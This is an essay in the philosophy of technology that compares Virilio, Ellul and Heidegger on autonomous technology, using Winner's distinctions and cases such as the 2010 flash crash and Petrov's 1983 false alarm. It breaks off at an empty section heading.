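# Paul Virilio, Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger on autonomous technology

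## What it means to call technology autonomous

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops or operates outside human direction. The American political theorist Langdon Winner named the idea and wrote the first long survey of it, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in which he used the term for every view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the French urbanist Paul Virilio often come up in discussions of the idea. Their subjects differ a good deal, but all three ask whether people still direct the technology they make.

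Most people assume that they control the technology they make. Winner divided this assumption into three beliefs: people know best what they themselves have made, they keep firm control of it, and it is neutral, so any benefit or harm depends on how they use it. The third belief is the core of the instrumental view, which holds that a technology is only a means and that we can judge only the ends it serves, such as whether someone uses a hammer to build a shed or break a window.

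In contrast to the instrumental view, the substantive view holds that technology itself shapes or displaces human ends, whatever its users intend. Andrew Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* treats the two views as a pair. When a town rebuilds itself around the car, for example, the shops move out to the ring road, and soon even people who would rather walk to buy bread need a car to get it. No driver has misused anything, yet the wish to get about has turned into the wish for a car. The instrumental view leaves out this change because it covers only what each driver does with the vehicle.

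Technological determinism, by contrast, is the claim that technical change is the main cause of social change. According to Winner, its strong form requires two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of change. Very few thinkers have accepted both. Societies change for many reasons (climate, religion, markets, politics), and nobody has found a way to isolate one and prove that it matters most. Influence also runs the other way, since societies shape the technologies they build.

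Winner did not want to abandon the idea of autonomous technology, though, and his best reason was a case from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the far north of Finland. In the 1960s the Skolts took up snowmobiles to make roundups faster. The snowmobiles did this, but herders no longer needed to spend the winter close to the animals, so tame herds went wild and only a massed drive of snowmobiles could gather them. The herds bore fewer calves, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Machines and repairs cost cash, many families sold their stock and gave up herding, and a community with little inequality soon had clear winners and losers. Pelto thought that neither technology alone nor culture alone explained the outcome. The chain of effects is easy to follow because it involves one small community and one machine. It would be far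 harder to trace in a large society with thousands of innovations under way at once.

The Skolts chose the snowmobile but not what came after it. This shows that determinism and autonomy are separate theses. If a government chose its machines carefully and they remade society just as it had planned, determinism would be true, but technology would still be under human direction.

### Four meanings of "beyond human control"

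The phrase "beyond human control" covers at least four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Calling technology autonomous can mean that technical development drives itself. A mail provider improves its spam filter, spammers find wording that gets through, and the provider improves the filter again. No one chose this series of changes as a whole, although someone chose each step, and neither side can stop alone without losing.

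It can also mean that technology replaces the ends people started with. Winner called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples was the machine-scored test, which began as a way to check on education and ended up helping to decide what education was. American schools prepared pupils for multiple-choice college entrance examinations that could not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' fears that schools would stop valuing it. Another example was speed-reading courses, which reduced the many possible purposes of reading to words per minute and the share of those words understood.

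A third possibility is that machines act too fast, or too intricately, for anyone to intervene. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, long before the driver could decide anything. Intricacy has the same effect. Winner pointed out that clerks once had to attend to each step of a bank transfer or travel booking, and that electronics had moved those steps into circuits where no one sees them. He worried about blame as well as understanding, because everyone inside a large system can cite "vast webs of extenuating circumstances" and, after a disaster, truthfully point to somebody else.

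Finally, the phrase can mean that we cannot choose how we understand the world. For example, someone who wakes on a free Saturday may immediately think of the day as a quantity of hours to use well or waste. She never decided to see it that way, and she cannot stop just by resolving to, because she would probably set aside time for the attempt and so still be treating the day as hours to use.

A technology can fit one of these claims without fitting the others. The airbag acts faster than its driver can, but engineers set the threshold at which it fires, regulators can order a recall, and the driver shares its purpose. The contest over spam continues without anyone directing it, but a person can take all morning over a single message. If the examination board froze its test for good, development would stop, but schools would still neglect whatever the test leaves out. Winner made the general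 point when he wrote that if there were never another technological breakthrough, "we would still face a host of problems" about what technology means in human life. A teacher may see exactly what her pupils have lost because of the test and resent it, so an end can be lost even when people's understanding is not captive. In the example of the free Saturday, there is no machine to switch off.

So evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another. Measuring how few seconds an operator has to react does not show whether anyone could have cancelled the machine before it entered service. The remedies differ too. A delay built into the controls might help where machines are too fast, and an agreement among rivals might halt a race. Neither would restore a school's reasons for teaching, and it is hard to say what measure could change a whole way of seeing.

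### What Winner doubted

Winner began by noting that "autonomous" is an odd word to apply to technology. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when an outside law rules it. If technology is autonomous, the outside law it has escaped must be the human will. Ellul concluded that people are not autonomous where technique is.

Winner was much less sure. He called the notion "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many level-headed people held it. The biologist René Dubos, for one, wrote that technology cannot in theory escape human control but that in practice it was taking an essentially independent course. Winner treated such remarks as symptoms of a failed expectation. People expect their tools to be intelligible and obedient, and they speak of "autonomous technology" when they keep meeting systems that are neither.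 He thought the relation between people and technology was no longer as simple as talk of "using tools" suggests, but he did not think that machines had wills or that nobody was in control.

He found a conditional argument, with nothing mysterious in it, in Ellul's claim that technical development is self-propelling. Technique will expand without limit if people everywhere want innovations, if every technical field has organised researchers, and if there is a stock of existing techniques to recombine. The argument is supported by how often different inventors make the same invention at about the same time. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber collected cases, including the telegraph and photography, and concluded that the telephone would have been invented in about 1876 whether Alexander Graham Bell or his rival Elisha Gray got there first.

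Winner still thought Ellul had several facts wrong. Ellul conflated science and technique, and he described a smooth accumulation of knowledge where historians of science find conflict and abrupt changes of direction. He also overlooked the gap between inventing a thing and adopting it, which can be very wide. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Winner also raised the possibility that the helplessness Ellul described might come from his method. Ellul studied society as a whole, at a level where individual decisions aren't visible, and someone who studies only that level is likely to conclude that they make no difference.

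To meet that worry, Winner looked for people who had felt the compulsion themselves. He found the physicist Werner Heisenberg, a prisoner of the Allies in 1945, telling his colleagues after Hiroshima that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, somebody else would have done so within a few years. The story is vivid but weak evidence, because Heisenberg reconstructed the conversation from memory, and a scientist who has just heard what his field has made possible has a strong motive to believe that it was unavoidable. Winner's other case is harder to interpret. In 1974 and 1975 an international group of molecular biologists suspended part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers. Winner stressed that the halt was short and was the first in memory, but it was called by researchers who, according to the thesis, were unable to stop.

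Winner replaced determinism with drift, in which many technologies, each developed for some narrow purpose, interact in ways that no person or institution foresees. He did not think this excused anyone. Unintended consequences, he wrote, are "not not intended", because planners seldom try to prevent them and societies have come to count on technology doing more than it was designed to do. People could have predicted and limited city noise, for example. His final diagnosis was "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", a condition from which people can wake. To help them do so, he suggested that groups agree to live without a car, a television or a telephone for a time and study what they missed. The proposal makes sense only if people are able to carry it out, so Winner, who named the theme of autonomous technology, stopped well short of its strongest form.

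Winner also knew that the idea of autonomous technology could serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, cited the power of modern technology to partly explain the scale of the regime's crimes. Winner rejected this excuse and found it telling that so many people had accepted it. The economist Seymour Melman, writing about the Pentagon, objected to the whole way of thinking: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner granted that such criticism made a great deal of sense. It does not refute all four claims, since commanders may be as bound by a way of seeing as everyone else. But anyone who says that a weapons programme runs itself has to account for the people who sign its budget every year.

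### The three writers

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) taught philosophy at Freiburg. His main text on the subject is "The Question Concerning Technology", a lecture he gave in 1953 and published the next year. He argued that the essence of technology is enframing, a way of revealing in which everything shows up as a resource to be ordered. This is a claim about how the world appears to people, and only indirectly about machines. Winner, however, quoted from *Discourse on Thinking*, where Heidegger says that technological advance can never be stopped and that its forces "have moved long since beyond [man's] will". Someone who read only that passage would think Heidegger was a theorist of runaway development.

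Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history of law and institutions at Bordeaux and wrote theology as a Protestant layman. *La Technique* appeared in 1954 and was published in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. His concept of "technique" is much broader than machinery. It includes the methods people have rationally chosen for efficiency in every field, from office routine to engineering. He believed that technique augments itself, and he wrote that it "has become autonomous". In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg counts him as a major substantive theorist of technology.

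Paul Virilio (1932–2018) came to the study of technology through architecture and war. In *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, Paolo Fabbri describes him as primarily an urbanist, who lived through the German invasion and the bombing of Nantes as a child and later directed the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris. Fabbri remarks that he was never recognized as a philosopher within French philosophy. In *Speed and Politics* (1977), Virilio set out dromology, his study of speed as a force in history and politics. In later books, including *The Original Accident* (2005), he examined the accident that every invention brings with it, as the ship brings the shipwreck, and the integral accident, which sets off other accidents and is no longer confined to one place.

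In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the American philosopher Douglas Kellner (1999) found "echoes" in Virilio of Heidegger's and Ellul's theories of autonomous technology, a term he credited to Winner. But he thought Virilio worked from more concrete models than Ellul did, such as war machines and devices that see in people's place, and was less inclined to fit everything into one system. *Dialogues between Paul Virilio and Chela Sandoval* also places Virilio in a history of European thinking about technology since Heidegger.

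An echo is a loose relation, and Kellner did not specify which kind of autonomy he meant. He wrote that Virilio posits "an autonomous force and power of technology", but also that Virilio wants to bring technology under human and political control, which suggests that Virilio thinks some kind of control is possible. Elsewhere in the essay, Kellner complained that Virilio has no politics with which to oppose technology. The following sections test Kellner's grouping of the three thinkers by examining which of the four claims each of them made.

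## Virilio on speed, war and the accident

Virilio's dromology, named after the Greek *dromos* (a race or course), starts from the historical claim that power belongs to whoever moves fastest. In an interview with John Armitage (1999), *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*, he explained that if time is money, then speed is power. Cavalry can ride down a crowd, and a king whose messengers outpace the news of a revolt can have troops waiting for the rebels. Virilio thought that every society forms a pyramid of speeds, with the fastest people at the top, and that it matches the pyramid of wealth.

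Virilio believed that war had done more than trade or industry to raise these speeds. His model case was the fortified town. Armitage's summary in *Beyond Postmodernism?* explains that the walls of a feudal town slowed attackers and regulated the movement of the people inside. In this account, once armies had powerful, mobile weapons, the walls no longer protected anyone, sieges gave way to a war of movement, and the feudal order ended too. In *Speed and Politics* (1977), Virilio concluded that there had been no industrial revolution, only a "dromocratic revolution", a change in the control of speed. He understood peacetime rules in the same way, seeing speed limits as a government's check on the power that mass motoring gives to the population. Artillery did make the old walls useless, but that doesn't show that trade or law had little to do with the end of feudalism, and Virilio offered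 no way to compare these causes.

Virilio came to think that preparing for war mattered more than fighting it, and he called permanent preparation pure war. In *Pure War* (1983), a book of conversations, Virilio and Lotringer traced it to the First World War, when governments found that they could not sustain a war economy unless they continued it in peacetime. Nuclear deterrence completed the shift to permanent preparation, because a state deters an attack only while its weapons are ready and up to date, so it has to keep designing and paying for weapons that it hopes never to use. Virilio told Armitage that although nuclear war never came, deterrence still set off an explosion of military science, whose products include satellites and the Internet.

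Virilio argued that before the twentieth century, acceleration was mostly a matter of transport. His date is late, because the electric telegraph had been sending messages almost instantly since the 1840s. He called the speeds of horses, trains and jets relative, because each is faster than the last but can also slow down. He called the speed of radio waves and light absolute, because they travel through empty space at about 300,000 kilometres a second, a limit that nothing can exceed. He thought absolute speed would make people sedentary, since someone who can see and hear distant places instantly has no reason to travel to them. His emblem for this inertia was Howard Hughes, the billionaire who shut himself up in a Las Vegas hotel room and watched the same film over and over.

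### The ship and the shipwreck

Virilio thought that people who admire the speed of a new machine tend to overlook the new kind of disaster that comes with it. He made the point in *The Museum of Accidents*, a 1986 essay for the opening of the science museum at La Villette in Paris. His examples included ships and shipwrecks, trains and derailments, aircraft and air crashes, and electricity and electrocution, and he concluded that acquiring a machine means acquiring a risk.

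Virilio borrowed his terms for the accident from Aristotle. For Aristotle, a substance is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a horse, and an accident is a feature it can gain or lose while remaining the same thing, such as being wet. In *Pure War*, Virilio claimed that the traditional order was being reversed: "the accident is becoming necessary and substance relative and contingent". This is partly a play on words, since Aristotle's accidents include a ship's colour as well as its sinking. But Virilio was serious in disputing Aristotle's view that there could be no science of accidents. He replied that simulators, which engineers use to rehearse failures before they happen, were the beginning of one.

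He wanted a museum to go with this science. Existing museums displayed machines that worked, and he thought it dishonest to leave out the breakdowns. His museum would show things as they failed, without displaying charred wreckage to satisfy morbid curiosity. The space shuttle Challenger had exploded on live television that January, and Virilio ended the essay by remarking that television was already the museum of accidents. In 2002–03 he staged an exhibition of accidents at the Fondation Cartier in Paris, with photographs, films and webcams. In a text from its catalogue, also called *The Museum of Accidents* (2006), he said that such a museum was needed to avert an integral accident, a chain reaction of disasters across the planet.

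Virilio told Armitage that the *Titanic* sank in one particular place. Trains derail and planes crash in particular places too, because these accidents belong to relative speeds. Once machines use the absolute speed of electromagnetic waves, an accident can become general. His example was the collapse of a stock exchange, since computerised trading spreads any trend instantly. In *Paul Virilio*, an interview for *Vice*, he told Caroline Dumoucel that he called such accidents integral because they "trigger other accidents". An accident that reaches everywhere isn't obviously the same as one that sets off others. The definition may have stayed loose because he had planned a book on the idea but hadn't yet written it when Dumoucel met him.

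### An argument for loss of control

Virilio never set out his case step by step. He compared his writing to a staircase on which he jumped from one idea to the next without developing either. Put together from *Speed and Politics* and the interviews, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every invention brings its own kind of accident.
2. Speed widens an accident's reach, until it no longer stays in one place.
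3. Speed shortens the time that people have to decide.
4. Military rivalry forces each side to adopt the faster system.

If all four are true, people will face accidents they can't contain or stop in time, and they won't be able to refuse the machines that cause them.

The first premise is true if it means that every machine can fail in some way of its own. Virilio made the stronger claim that the accident is necessary. Arithmetic gives this some support. If each voyage independently has a chance *p* of ending in a wreck, the chance of at least one wreck in *n* voyages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one wreck in 50,000 voyages is more than 99 per cent, although any given passenger will very probably arrive. But people can change *p*. When it is one in a million, the chance over the same 50,000 voyages is only about 5 per cent. Virilio himself blamed the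 Challenger disaster on NASA's complacency about the risks, which implies that a less complacent agency might have avoided it.

Speed alone doesn't make an accident spread, contrary to the second premise. A live broadcast of a train crash reaches millions of people at once without causing other trains to derail. An accident spreads when other systems depend on the one that failed and react to it. It can also spread slowly, as it did at Chernobyl, one of Virilio's own examples, where the wind carried the fallout.

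### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets are a much better example for Virilio, because their parts react to one another quickly. On 6 May 2010, a large American trader set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule was dangerous because when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though few people want to keep what they buy, and the program responds by selling faster.

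E-Mini futures fell 5 per cent within four and a half minutes, and a fund tracking the same index fell 6 per cent, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported. Traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the fund helped spread the fall from one market to the other. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points that afternoon but finished 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices steadied.

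Virilio was right about the chain reaction, but the flash crash stayed within the financial markets, which reversed most of it within hours. He was cautious about such cases himself, and called the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s "almost an integral accident". It is also unclear whether the fastest equipment was to blame. In one survey, more than 80 per cent of American financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main causes of the day's turmoil, but *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders had behaved much as they had on the previous three days and had not caused the crash.

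No one could have judged the situation in those five seconds. The pause worked because people had decided in advance when trading should stop. Virilio came close to this point in *Speed and Politics*, where he quoted Andrew Stratton's remark that automation moves human error from the moment of action to the moment of design. Virilio took the remark as more evidence that human decision was disappearing, but if error can move to the design stage, then human control can move there too.

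### How many minutes?

Virilio's main evidence for the third premise comes from nuclear strategy. In the last part of *Speed and Politics*, he wrote that in 1962 the superpowers had fifteen minutes' warning of an attack, and that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut American warning time to thirty seconds. By 1972 the normal warning time was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for "satellite weapons". He expected it to drop below one minute, which would leave heads of state no time to reflect and hand the decision for war to a few computer programs.

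Most of these figures don't support Virilio's point. A missile took about half an hour to fly between the American and Soviet heartlands in both 1962 and 1972. It could hardly have gone much faster, because at about 8 kilometres a second an object goes into orbit instead of coming down. The fifteen minutes was roughly the time left once the radars of the period had detected the missile. By the early 1970s American satellites could detect the launch itself, which gave the United States more warning of an attack from Soviet territory.

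The thirty seconds cannot be a flight time either. If we ignore air resistance, the Earth's curvature and the time the engine burns, a missile on the arc that needs the least energy flies a distance *R* in about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile from Cuba would take about ten minutes to reach Washington, some 1,800 kilometres away. Even Key West, 170 kilometres from Havana, would be three minutes away. The warning could have been much shorter than the flight, but mainly because the American early-warning radars faced north. A missile from a submarine at a similar distance from Washington would also take about ten minutes. Virilio's falling numbers therefore combine the effects of faster weapons, nearer launch sites and badly placed radars, but he treated the whole series as the progress of speed.

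Virilio half admitted this a few pages later. He noted that new submarine missiles with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres would let both sides pull their forces back towards home. Without this retreat, he thought, the time to decide would already have shrunk to nothing. The retreat lengthened the missiles' flight again, which means that the superpowers could regain time by moving their forces farther apart.

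Ten minutes, or even half an hour, is little time to decide whether to start a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Physics Today recounts that he judged the alarm false, chiefly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and nothing appeared on ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, the warning system had malfunctioned, and Petrov broke protocol by pausing.

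Petrov's decision is evidence against any claim that speed had already removed people from nuclear decisions, but it also shows why Virilio worried. Petrov could question the warning because the Soviet system had put a person between the computer and the leadership, and radar could confirm his judgement only because there were minutes in which to check. Thirty seconds would not have allowed that second check. The third premise therefore holds as a conditional claim that if states let the time shrink that far and hand the decision to machines, nobody will be able to do what Petrov did.

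### Can rivals refuse a faster weapon?

Whether states would let that happen depends on the fourth premise. Virilio asked whether one country can deter another from inventing new weapons, and answered "Absolutely not." He reasoned that the threat to use a nuclear weapon prevents its use, but the threat stays credible only if each side keeps improving its missiles. Old weapons could stop an enemy from moving, but the new ones keep both sides in the arms race, so the war machine becomes its owners' main enemy.

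This is a good description of the pressure that rivals put on each other, but it doesn't show that they have to give in, and *Speed and Politics* contains a counterexample. A defence against supersonic missiles would have left so little time that a leader might have had to let the lowest level of command fire at once. To avoid this, Virilio wrote, the superpowers gave up anti-missile defence. Their 1972 treaty did allow each of them a small system. Ten years after the book appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including some that could reach their targets in around ten minutes. That treaty collapsed in 2019, so such restraint can be temporary. But an agreement that lasted three decades is hard to explain if military rivalry forces every step.

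The remaining argument supports a narrower conclusion than Virilio's. People can lose the power to intervene once a fast, tightly connected system starts to fail. Such a system is "beyond human control" in the sense that it acts too quickly for anyone to stop it. But Virilio did not prove that people have lost the power to decide beforehand whether or how to build it.

### Kellner's objections and Hill's defence

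Kellner thought that Virilio had taken weapons as his model for all technology. He argued that Virilio replaced Marx's economic determinism with a "military-technological determinism", in which armies and their machines drive everything else. This left out capitalism, since companies adopt new technology for profit whether or not the military wants it. It also ignored the people who turn technology to their own purposes. The armed forces had paid for much of the early development of large, centralised computers, but by the 1990s individuals had personal computers and political groups were organising online. Kellner thought Virilio's work did not account for them, and called his writing on information technology "shrilly technophobic".

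Virilio rejected this last description. He told Armitage that he did not object to technology as such, only to "the logic behind it", and that he was a fan of Apple. He wanted to be an "art critic of technology", because people accept criticism of paintings and music but expect only applause for machines. When Dumoucel asked whether he was against progress, he said no, and that he was fighting the propaganda of progress.

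Hill (2020), in *Speed and Pessimism*, builds a fuller defence on these remarks. He grants that the usual complaints about Virilio's gloom and exaggeration have some merit, but he thinks Virilio exaggerated on purpose, describing the worst outcome so that readers would reject it. One of Hill's examples is the "terminal-man", a housebound figure always in front of his screens, who appears in several of Virilio's books. Hardly anybody lives like that, but Hill reads the figure as a caricature that draws attention to the common habit of using a screen to avoid the demands of a person who is physically present.

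This is a good answer to the charge of technophobia, but if Virilio inflated his claims to wake people up, they can't also measure how much control people have lost. The thirty-second figure for Cuba may work very well as a warning, but Kennedy's advisers would have needed the real number.

Kellner's other objections are stronger. The charge of determinism is fair where Virilio called the next weapon inevitable, but not where he praised or proposed restraint. Virilio has a partial reply to the objection about capitalism. Armitage quotes him as wanting a political economy of speed in addition to one of wealth, and he said he loathed the monopolies of Microsoft and Time Warner. But he seldom explained how profit produces speed. Premise four does not explain why the traders of May 2010, who faced no enemy army, wanted fast machines.

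The objection about political agency is the hardest to answer. Virilio described himself to Armitage as "a disappointed man of the left" whose politics now consisted of working with homeless people. In *Paul Virilio and Media Theory*, Dawes quotes Virilio's view that "only critique is possible right now". Dawes also reports a newer complaint from Adi Kuntsman and Armond Towns, who ask who gets to move fast and who has to stay put, and point out that surveillance and militarisation fall more heavily on some racial groups than on others. Virilio's pyramid of speeds was a natural place to take up that question, but he often wrote as though everyone were accelerating together. In 1977 he argued that disarmament would have to begin with slowing weapons down, but he did not say who could do this or how.

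## Ellul's technique compared with Virilio's speed

Ellul's theory explains why the traders of May 2010 wanted faster machines, which military rivalry doesn't. Faster machines get better results, and Ellul thought people in every modern occupation had come to choose their methods by results alone. He called the sum of these methods technique. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, quotes his definition: "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. "Absolute" here means the best available at a given stage of development.

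In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) treated machines as only part of technique. He also included economic plans, although drawing one up takes no particular physical movement, and even a method of chewing based on nutritional science. The economist Jean Fourastié had defined technical progress as growth in output from a fixed amount of labour or raw material. Ellul objected that this left out the techniques that had advanced furthest, such as surgery and the hydrogen bomb, which have nothing to do with output.

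In a loose sense, techniques are as old as flint tools. Ellul thought that earlier societies used a few local methods, seldom tried to improve them, and fitted them into a life governed mostly by custom. This changed around 1800, when five conditions happened to coincide: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be reshaped, and a clear intention to apply technique. Because he attributed the change to coincidence, he wasn't claiming that technology had always been bound to escape control.

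### Six features of technique

Ellul gave modern technique six features, starting with automatism, which means that the method is settled by calculation. He argued that once the figures show one method works better, people don't really choose it, just as they don't choose whether 4 is larger than 3. His example was a surgical operation that used to be impossible. Once surgeons can perform it, he wrote, it is no longer a matter of choice. A surgeon can still refuse to learn it, but the operation will spread anyway, because her patients will go to a colleague who has learned it and her hospital will ask why her patients die more often.

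Self-augmentation is the growth of technique that follows. A new technique solves one problem but creates others, often in several fields. People hand these to specialists, whose solutions create more problems. The historian Arnold Toynbee hoped that better organisation would make up for the troubles of mechanisation. Ellul compared this to digging a new hole to fill an old one.

Ellul used "monism" to mean that techniques form a single whole, so nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad. He argued that physicists had to develop the atomic bomb before they could produce nuclear power. But Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and Canada and Japan have nuclear power stations but no bombs. Ellul could more safely have argued that building a uranium-fuelled reactor brings a country closer to having the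 material for a bomb, whether or not it wants one, because the reactor makes plutonium.

Ellul also thought that each technique makes others necessary, which he called their linking together. Machines produced so many goods that factory owners needed new commercial methods to sell them. Making and selling on this scale drew people into cities, which needed planning. He thought cities also needed mass entertainment, because urban life would be intolerable without it. The result is universalism, the spread of technique over the whole map and into activities that seem least suited to it. Ports on every continent have to suit the same ships, and even a film-maker who cares nothing for efficiency needs finance and distribution.

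In Ellul's account, autonomy is the sum of the other five features of technique. He held that technical progress now steers economic and political change, rather than the reverse. He thought that technique had also escaped moral judgement, because the people who apply it ask only whether a method works and disregard objections on other grounds.

### What autonomy leaves to people

Ellul often wrote as if technique were a person, as when he said it "tolerates no judgment from without". Heystee argues that he didn't mean this literally, since technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out, and tries to restate his claims with people as the subjects. This works well for self-augmentation, because engineers who solve one problem leave others for engineers to solve. But Heystee admits that some claims can't be restated this way, especially those about autonomy. This is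 a reason to suspect that autonomy adds something the other five features don't support.

In Ellul's account, people still act and may even control particular devices. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, explains that for Ellul the whole complex of techniques has outgrown control "even if we are able to govern individual technologies". A city can ban electric scooters, for example, but it will probably defend the ban with injury figures and a cost estimate, so the decision still rests on efficiency.

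Ellul defined technique to exclude every choice that people make for reasons other than efficiency. On this view, a man who runs over his neighbour isn't misusing a technique, because "technique" covers only the efficient use of the car. A monk who copies a book by hand because he loves the work isn't doing anything technical either. Ellul's claim that efficiency alone governs technique is therefore true by definition. He also made an empirical claim, that choices like the monk's are becoming rarer and matter less. He gave many examples of this but no way to measure it.

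Heystee applies the argument to artificial intelligence, and concludes that people who fear a future out-of-control AI have overlooked that their society already pursues efficiency instead of human ends. Even if that is right, the two dangers are different, because a society could recover its sense of purpose and still build a machine it couldn't switch off.

### Efficiency and speed

"Nothing equals the perfection of our war machines," Ellul wrote. He thought armies organised their transport and supplies more precisely than any civilian body did, because the smallest error in war could lead to countless deaths. Ellul therefore saw war as the place where the pressure to be efficient is strongest, whereas Virilio saw it as the source of that pressure. On Virilio's theory, technology would therefore lose its main driving force in a lasting peace, while on Ellul's, hospitals, banks and offices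 would go on improving their methods much as before.

Speed and efficiency can also conflict. The drag on a ship rises roughly with the square of its speed, and so does the fuel it burns over a given distance. A ship that slows down by 20 per cent therefore burns about 36 per cent less fuel on the same route (0.8² = 0.64). Container lines began to slow their ships to save fuel when it became expensive in 2007 and 2008. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a jumbo jet but burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and no airline has flown faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003.

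Virilio could reply that power had by then moved from vehicles to signals, which travel at absolute speed. But he had treated the speed of vehicles as a driving force of history, and these cases fit Ellul's account better. The fit isn't perfect, because the best speed for a ship changed with the price of oil, and Ellul denied that economic conditions still determine technical progress.

Ellul's subject is also broader than Virilio's. Efficiency can govern anything people do, including chewing, whereas Virilio usually wrote about particular machines. Cinema is one of the few subjects they share. In *War and Cinema* (1984), as Kellner recounts, Virilio connected film with the battlefield, where armies used it to track the enemy's strength and movements. Ellul saw film as one of the things that make a technical society bearable. In the American edition of *The Technological Society* (1964),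 he described a man who comes home from a hygienic, carefully arranged workplace with nervous fatigue instead of tired muscles, then goes to the cinema and lives for an hour or two as he might have wished to live.

Virilio's claims are narrower than Ellul's and so easier to check. A missile's flight time can be calculated, but it is hard to think of an observation that would show whether all techniques form one system. However, Virilio's discussion of missiles does little to explain why a hospital or a tax office works as it does.

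### Harm without an accident

Ellul's cinema-goer is unhappy even though nothing has gone wrong in his life and his employer has done everything possible to reduce his fatigue. Ellul explains such harm more generally by arguing that technical progress is ambivalent. He divided this argument into four claims in a 1962 essay, "The Technological Order", and again in *The Technological Bluff* (1988): all technical progress involves some loss, it raises more problems than it solves, its harmful effects are inseparable from its good ones, and some of its effects are unforeseeable.

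Ellul considered technique ambivalent rather than neutral. He thought that careful use of a tool for a good purpose produces good and harm together, whereas on the instrumental view it produces a good result. For example, a correctly prescribed antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it, which helps the patient but also leaves more room for any resistant bacteria that survive.

A technology's harms can sometimes be separated from its benefits. Refiners took the lead out of petrol, for example, and cars still ran. Ellul's claim that progress raises more problems than it solves is the weakest of the four, because there is no common unit for counting problems. Vaccination ended smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it is hard to name any problems vaccination raised that outweigh this.

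Virilio's accident also comes with the invention, but it is usually a breakdown. If engineers built a car that never crashed, Virilio's accident would disappear, while Ellul's harm might grow, because people would drive more and towns would give more space to roads. The contrast isn't complete, since Virilio also worried about machines that work as intended, such as screens that leave people with no reason to go out.

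Virilio and Ellul differ more sharply over foresight. Virilio's science of accidents makes sense only if people can learn what to expect, and Ellul was much less hopeful that they could. He wrote that a driver knows the accelerator will make the car go faster, but that because of constant invention, people seldom keep a technique with predictable results for long.

### Did Virilio draw on Ellul?

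Ellul could have influenced Virilio, since Ellul's book appeared 23 years before *Speed and Politics*. The most direct evidence is one answer in the 1999 interview, when Armitage asked whether Virilio saw himself as part of a French Catholic moral tradition that might include Ellul or the existentialist philosopher Gabriel Marcel. Virilio replied that he saw "linkages, especially with Jacques Ellul", rather than with Marcel, who belonged to an earlier generation. He added that he couldn't really place himself in a Catholic tradition.

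Kellner reports that Virilio, when asked who had influenced him, "affirmed the influence of Ellul". This overstates what Virilio said. Two writers can share a subject or a religion without either having learned from the other. The question also wrongly linked Ellul, a Protestant, with Catholicism, and Kellner repeats the mistake when he connects Ellul with a "tradition of Catholic critique".

Earlier in the same interview, Virilio described his intellectual origins. He named the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had taught him, as well as Edmund Husserl and the Gestalt psychologists, and said the main influence on his work was the Second World War. He didn't mention Ellul. That proves little, since people leave names out, but it would have been natural to mention him here.

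Kellner's note on the point also cites a passage in Virilio's *Open Sky* (1995) without quoting it. A citation of Ellul would show that Virilio knew his work, but evidence that he built on it would have to be an idea in Virilio that is hard to explain without Ellul. The obvious candidates don't qualify, because Virilio took his vocabulary for the accident from Aristotle and traced his interest in speed to the war.

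Michael Morelli makes the fullest case for a connection between Ellul and Virilio in *Theology, Ethics, and Technology in the Work of Jacques Ellul and Paul Virilio* (2021). He examines biographical and textual links between them, places both in postwar France, and reads them as the beginning of a theological tradition that exposes technology as the chief idol of the modern world. He suggests that their deaths may have kept this tradition from maturing.

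Jack Esselink, who reviewed the book for the *Ellul Forum* (2022), praised its account of each man and found their views "surprisingly complementary". But he thought the book was weakest when it tried to show what they had in common, because there is little evidence of contact between them and much of the argument rests on what might have happened. The *Ellul Forum* belongs to a society devoted to Ellul, so its reviewer had no obvious reason to play down Ellul's influence. The two men may well be worth discussing together, but calling them a tradition implies that one passed something on to the other.

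### Two Christian critics

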